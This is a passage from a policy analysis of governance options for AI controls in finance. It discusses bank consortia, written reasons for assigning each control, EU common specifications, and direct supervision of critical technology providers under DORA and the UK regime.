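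Financial firms have already organised themselves in a related field, cloud computing. In 2017 Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, started a group through which European banks and insurers audit cloud providers together. Microsoft and Google have both gone through its audits. Large providers will evidently cooperate with organised customers, at least when financial regulators expect those customers to audit them.

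Deployers may need a supplier's help to understand the technology. BMW, Shell, JPMorgan Chase and other large companies formed the Open Data Center Alliance in 2010 to set out what they wanted from cloud suppliers. Their technical adviser was Intel, which sold the chips in most of those suppliers' servers. A group could reduce this conflict of interest by sending written questions to several competing providers and publishing the answers.

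Competition law also limits what a deployer-only group can do. Banks compete with one another, so they should not agree on the price they will pay or on a boycott of one supplier. Agreeing on voluntary technical requirements is usually safer. A larger drawback is that the group would probably consist mostly of big banks, which could write excellent rules on notice of model updates and still ignore the borrowers whom the models reject.

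### Giving a reason for each assignment

Another safeguard would require a standard's drafters to explain why they made only one party responsible for a control. For notice of model updates, they might write that the provider should announce each change because it knows the date, and every customer would otherwise have to pay to find out. They would also include the expected cost to each side and any unresolved objections.

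Publishing an explanation of why each control is assigned to the customer or the provider directly affects how the work is divided. It would also identify controls that fall on customers only because the framework is addressed to them, which seems to be the usual reason at FINOS. A bank could use the explanation when negotiating a contract.

The closest evidence comes from government. American agencies have to explain their rules, and courts can reject a poor explanation. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned a decision to drop a requirement for automatic seat belts or airbags in new cars, because the agency had not explained why it did not just require airbags. No court routinely reviews a consortium's reasons, so its members could write "the customer is best placed to do this" beside 50 controls without explaining further. Members may also have to rely on the provider's own figure for what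 a control would cost it.

At half an hour per control, a group would need about 124 hours of meetings to explain all 247 controls in the AI Controls Matrix. It could save most of that time by explaining only the controls that more than one party could realistically carry out.

This rule is less necessary for harmonised standards because the AI Act itself assigns most of the duties. The European Commission's checklist for assessing these standards also requires them to regulate a product's design and properties, not a particular company's competence or resources.

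### Replacing the committee's text

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write its own rules, called common specifications, if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, depart from the request or deliver standards that do not adequately address fundamental rights. The Commission must also have no suitable standard to cite and expect none within a reasonable time.

The Commission has to consult an advisory forum that includes companies, civil society and academics before it adopts common specifications, and a committee of national governments votes on the text. Companies that follow the specifications get the same presumption of conformity as those that follow a harmonised standard. A company that uses another method has to show that the method is at least equivalent. The Commission has used similar powers before, for example in 2022, when it set performance requirements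 for blood tests that detect HIV and other serious infections.

In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission said it was not planning common specifications for AI. It might issue guidance to fill gaps while the standards were late, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance would help companies understand the law but would not give them a presumption of conformity.

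The Commission's power to write the standards itself may be useful even if it never does so, because experts who want to keep control of the text have a reason to write one the Commission will accept. But the threat is only as credible as the Commission's ability to do the work. It had seven officials registered as observers on the AI committee, two of whom were less active. Writing a dozen technical documents would take many more people, and the Commission might have to recruit some of them from the companies whose influence it was trying to limit.

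DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a trade association for technology companies, objected early on to the Commission writing specifications intended to replace standards. It argued that people in the standards bodies know how to write standards that are "workable in everyday practice". The point about expertise is fair, though the association's members would also lose influence if the Commission did the drafting.

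Having a public body write the standards would not guarantee an open process either. Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade, finds it unclear how the drafting would work in practice, even as the Commission tries to use common specifications more widely. An advisory opinion published by the European Commission (2023) had suggested a consistent approach across EU laws. Without a clear procedure, companies could lobby officials in private instead of arguing with other experts in a committee.

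#### The twin-track proposal

Karen Yeung, a professor at the University of Birmingham, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, want to use common specifications from the start for some subjects. University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes their two tracks:

- The standards bodies would keep standards that mainly help products work together or set minimum levels of health and safety protection.
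- The Commission would preside over standards that affect many groups in different settings, especially where their interests conflict with the provider's or the subject is politically contentious.

A specification for connecting a chatbot to a database would belong on the first track. A test for whether a lending model discriminates would belong on the second, because the committee has to decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable, and engineers have no special authority to decide that.

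Many AI controls would be harder to assign to a track. Notice of a model update, for example, determines whether the provider or the customer pays for testing, even though it looks like a technical matter. Yeung and Shaw accept that someone still has to work out the criteria for choosing a track and the procedures for the second one. Providers would have a strong interest in that choice, so the same dispute could recur over whether a subject was "technical".

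The twin-track proposal also requires an earlier decision than Article 41 of the Act does. Under Article 41, the Commission steps in after the standards bodies have failed, when companies may urgently need a text. A twin-track system would let it plan an open consultation from the beginning, but would require a larger public staff and probably attract fewer contributions from experts whose employers now pay for their time.

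### Supervising providers directly

A financial supervisor can also impose duties directly on providers, whatever a consortium has written. About half the participants in OSFI's Canadian workshop poll chose something close to this. The EU and the UK now have such systems for companies whose failure could disrupt many financial firms. A cloud outage in October 2025 showed the danger when it affected numerous financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*.

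| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 |
| Who designates providers | Three European financial authorities | The Treasury, usually on the regulators' advice |
| Designated by early December 2026 | 19, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft | 9, including AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle |
| OpenAI or Anthropic designated | No | No |
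| Who oversees them | One of the three authorities, as lead overseer | The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) |

#### The EU

To designate critical technology providers, the EU authorities started with the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they then assessed each provider's importance to the financial system, its role in essential functions and how easily firms could replace it. Providers could respond before the final decision. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) reports that the list of designated providers also includes data centre and network companies and suppliers of specialised financial technology.

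The lead overseer can demand information, inspect a provider and recommend changes. Its recommendations can cover software updates and any contract terms that could make a failure spread. The provider then has 60 days to agree to comply or explain why it won't.

If a provider withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the overseer can impose daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. A company with annual revenue of €365 billion could owe €10 million a day. But the overseer cannot penalize a provider just for rejecting a recommendation. In that case, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service. This also hurts the customers, so supervisors may be reluctant to do it when banks cannot easily replace the provider.

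Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that European supervisors' control over cloud providers could be limited, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

DORA also gives banks some help with providers that are not on the list. If a technology service supports a critical function, the bank's contract must include rights to audit the provider, notice of developments that could seriously affect the service, and a plan for leaving. A small bank can tell an AI company that the law requires these terms, which is much stronger than asking for a favour. The bank may still lack the staff to use its audit rights.

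#### The UK

The UK's designation of four cloud companies took effect on 13 July 2026. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three payment and financial software companies (Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3). BlackRock, one of whose employees was named vice chair of FINOS's board in 2025, is therefore a regulated supplier as well as a customer.

The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains that designated companies must manage the risks to their critical services and communicate promptly with regulators and customers, particularly during major incidents. The duty to communicate promptly addresses late notice of incidents, a risk missing from both the FINOS risk catalogue and the Financial Stability Board's draft list. Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*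 compares the six fundamental rules for these companies to the general principles that banks already follow. More detailed rules require the designated companies to test how they would cope with severe disruption, assess their own compliance every year and plan for an orderly end to a service.

One of these rules requires a designated company to assess, test and approve a change to a critical service before introducing it. For an ordinary cloud service, this is close to what banks want. But the rule is meant to prevent disruption, and a model update can change which customers get a loan without causing an outage.

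#### Whether AI models count

Both systems can cover AI, but so far they do so mainly through cloud companies. Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the UK's oversight applies only to specific services that matter to the whole financial system. A model hosted by Microsoft or AWS would be covered only if it formed part of such a service. The company that trained the model has no direct duties unless the Treasury designates that company too.

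This leaves out an important part of the supply chain. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that figure from a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA. High-materiality systems are roughly those that matter most to a firm. Some of the third-party AI probably comes through designated clouds, so the figure does not show how much of it escapes supervision.

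EU officials expect to extend their list, and indicated at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who helps direct DORA oversight, said that AI companies had shown interest in joining, but he gave no timetable. Banks may prefer to buy from a company that a regulator watches, which would explain the interest. It could also mean that the companies do not expect the duties to be very burdensome.

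The UK could not act immediately either. HM Treasury (2024) expected to take about six months to decide on each recommendation, so if the regulators recommended a model developer in December 2026, its designation would probably not take effect before mid-2027.

Supervision aims to keep services running and secure, which is a narrower purpose than that of a good set of AI controls. A provider could satisfy its overseer while raising prices sharply or selling a model that treats some borrowers unfairly. Banks remain responsible under both systems for managing their suppliers. Hospitals benefit from this supervision only if a provider makes the same improvements for all its customers.

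### What the safeguards would cost

Every extra procedure takes time, and delay can hurt the people a standard is meant to protect. The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI partly because the standards were late. Having participants name their employers would add almost no delay, because they already know whom they work for. Written reasons and full public consultations would add more, so it makes sense to reserve them for controls that shift significant costs or risks between parties.

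A strict conflict-of-interest rule could also deprive a committee of what providers know about their models. The committee can keep most of that knowledge by letting providers explain and comment but not edit the final assignment. Some providers will contribute less if they cannot control the result, but the committee can make up part of that loss by asking their competitors the same questions.

Providers might leave the standards body. In 2004 people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera set up their own group to develop HTML, the language of web pages, because they disagreed with the direction of the World Wide Web Consortium. In 2019 the consortium agreed to let that group maintain the main standard. The browser makers had leverage because a web standard is of little use if browsers don't follow it. An AI provider could similarly ignore a control that only it can carry out. It would have more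 trouble replacing a list of bank controls, because banks and their supervisors would have to accept the new one.

Large companies can comply with most of these safeguards without losing much influence. For example, a provider with 12 employees on four national committees can keep them all there after disclosing them. It can also fill in the disclosure forms easily, while a patient group with one part-time volunteer may give up. Disclosure rules should therefore be short, and standards groups that want a better balance also need to limit votes or pay for other participants' time.

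The UK regulators are seeking views until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of supervision, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). If providers pay, they may pass some of the cost on to banks. But providers cannot avoid supervision by moving to a friendlier consortium, because only the Treasury can end a designation.
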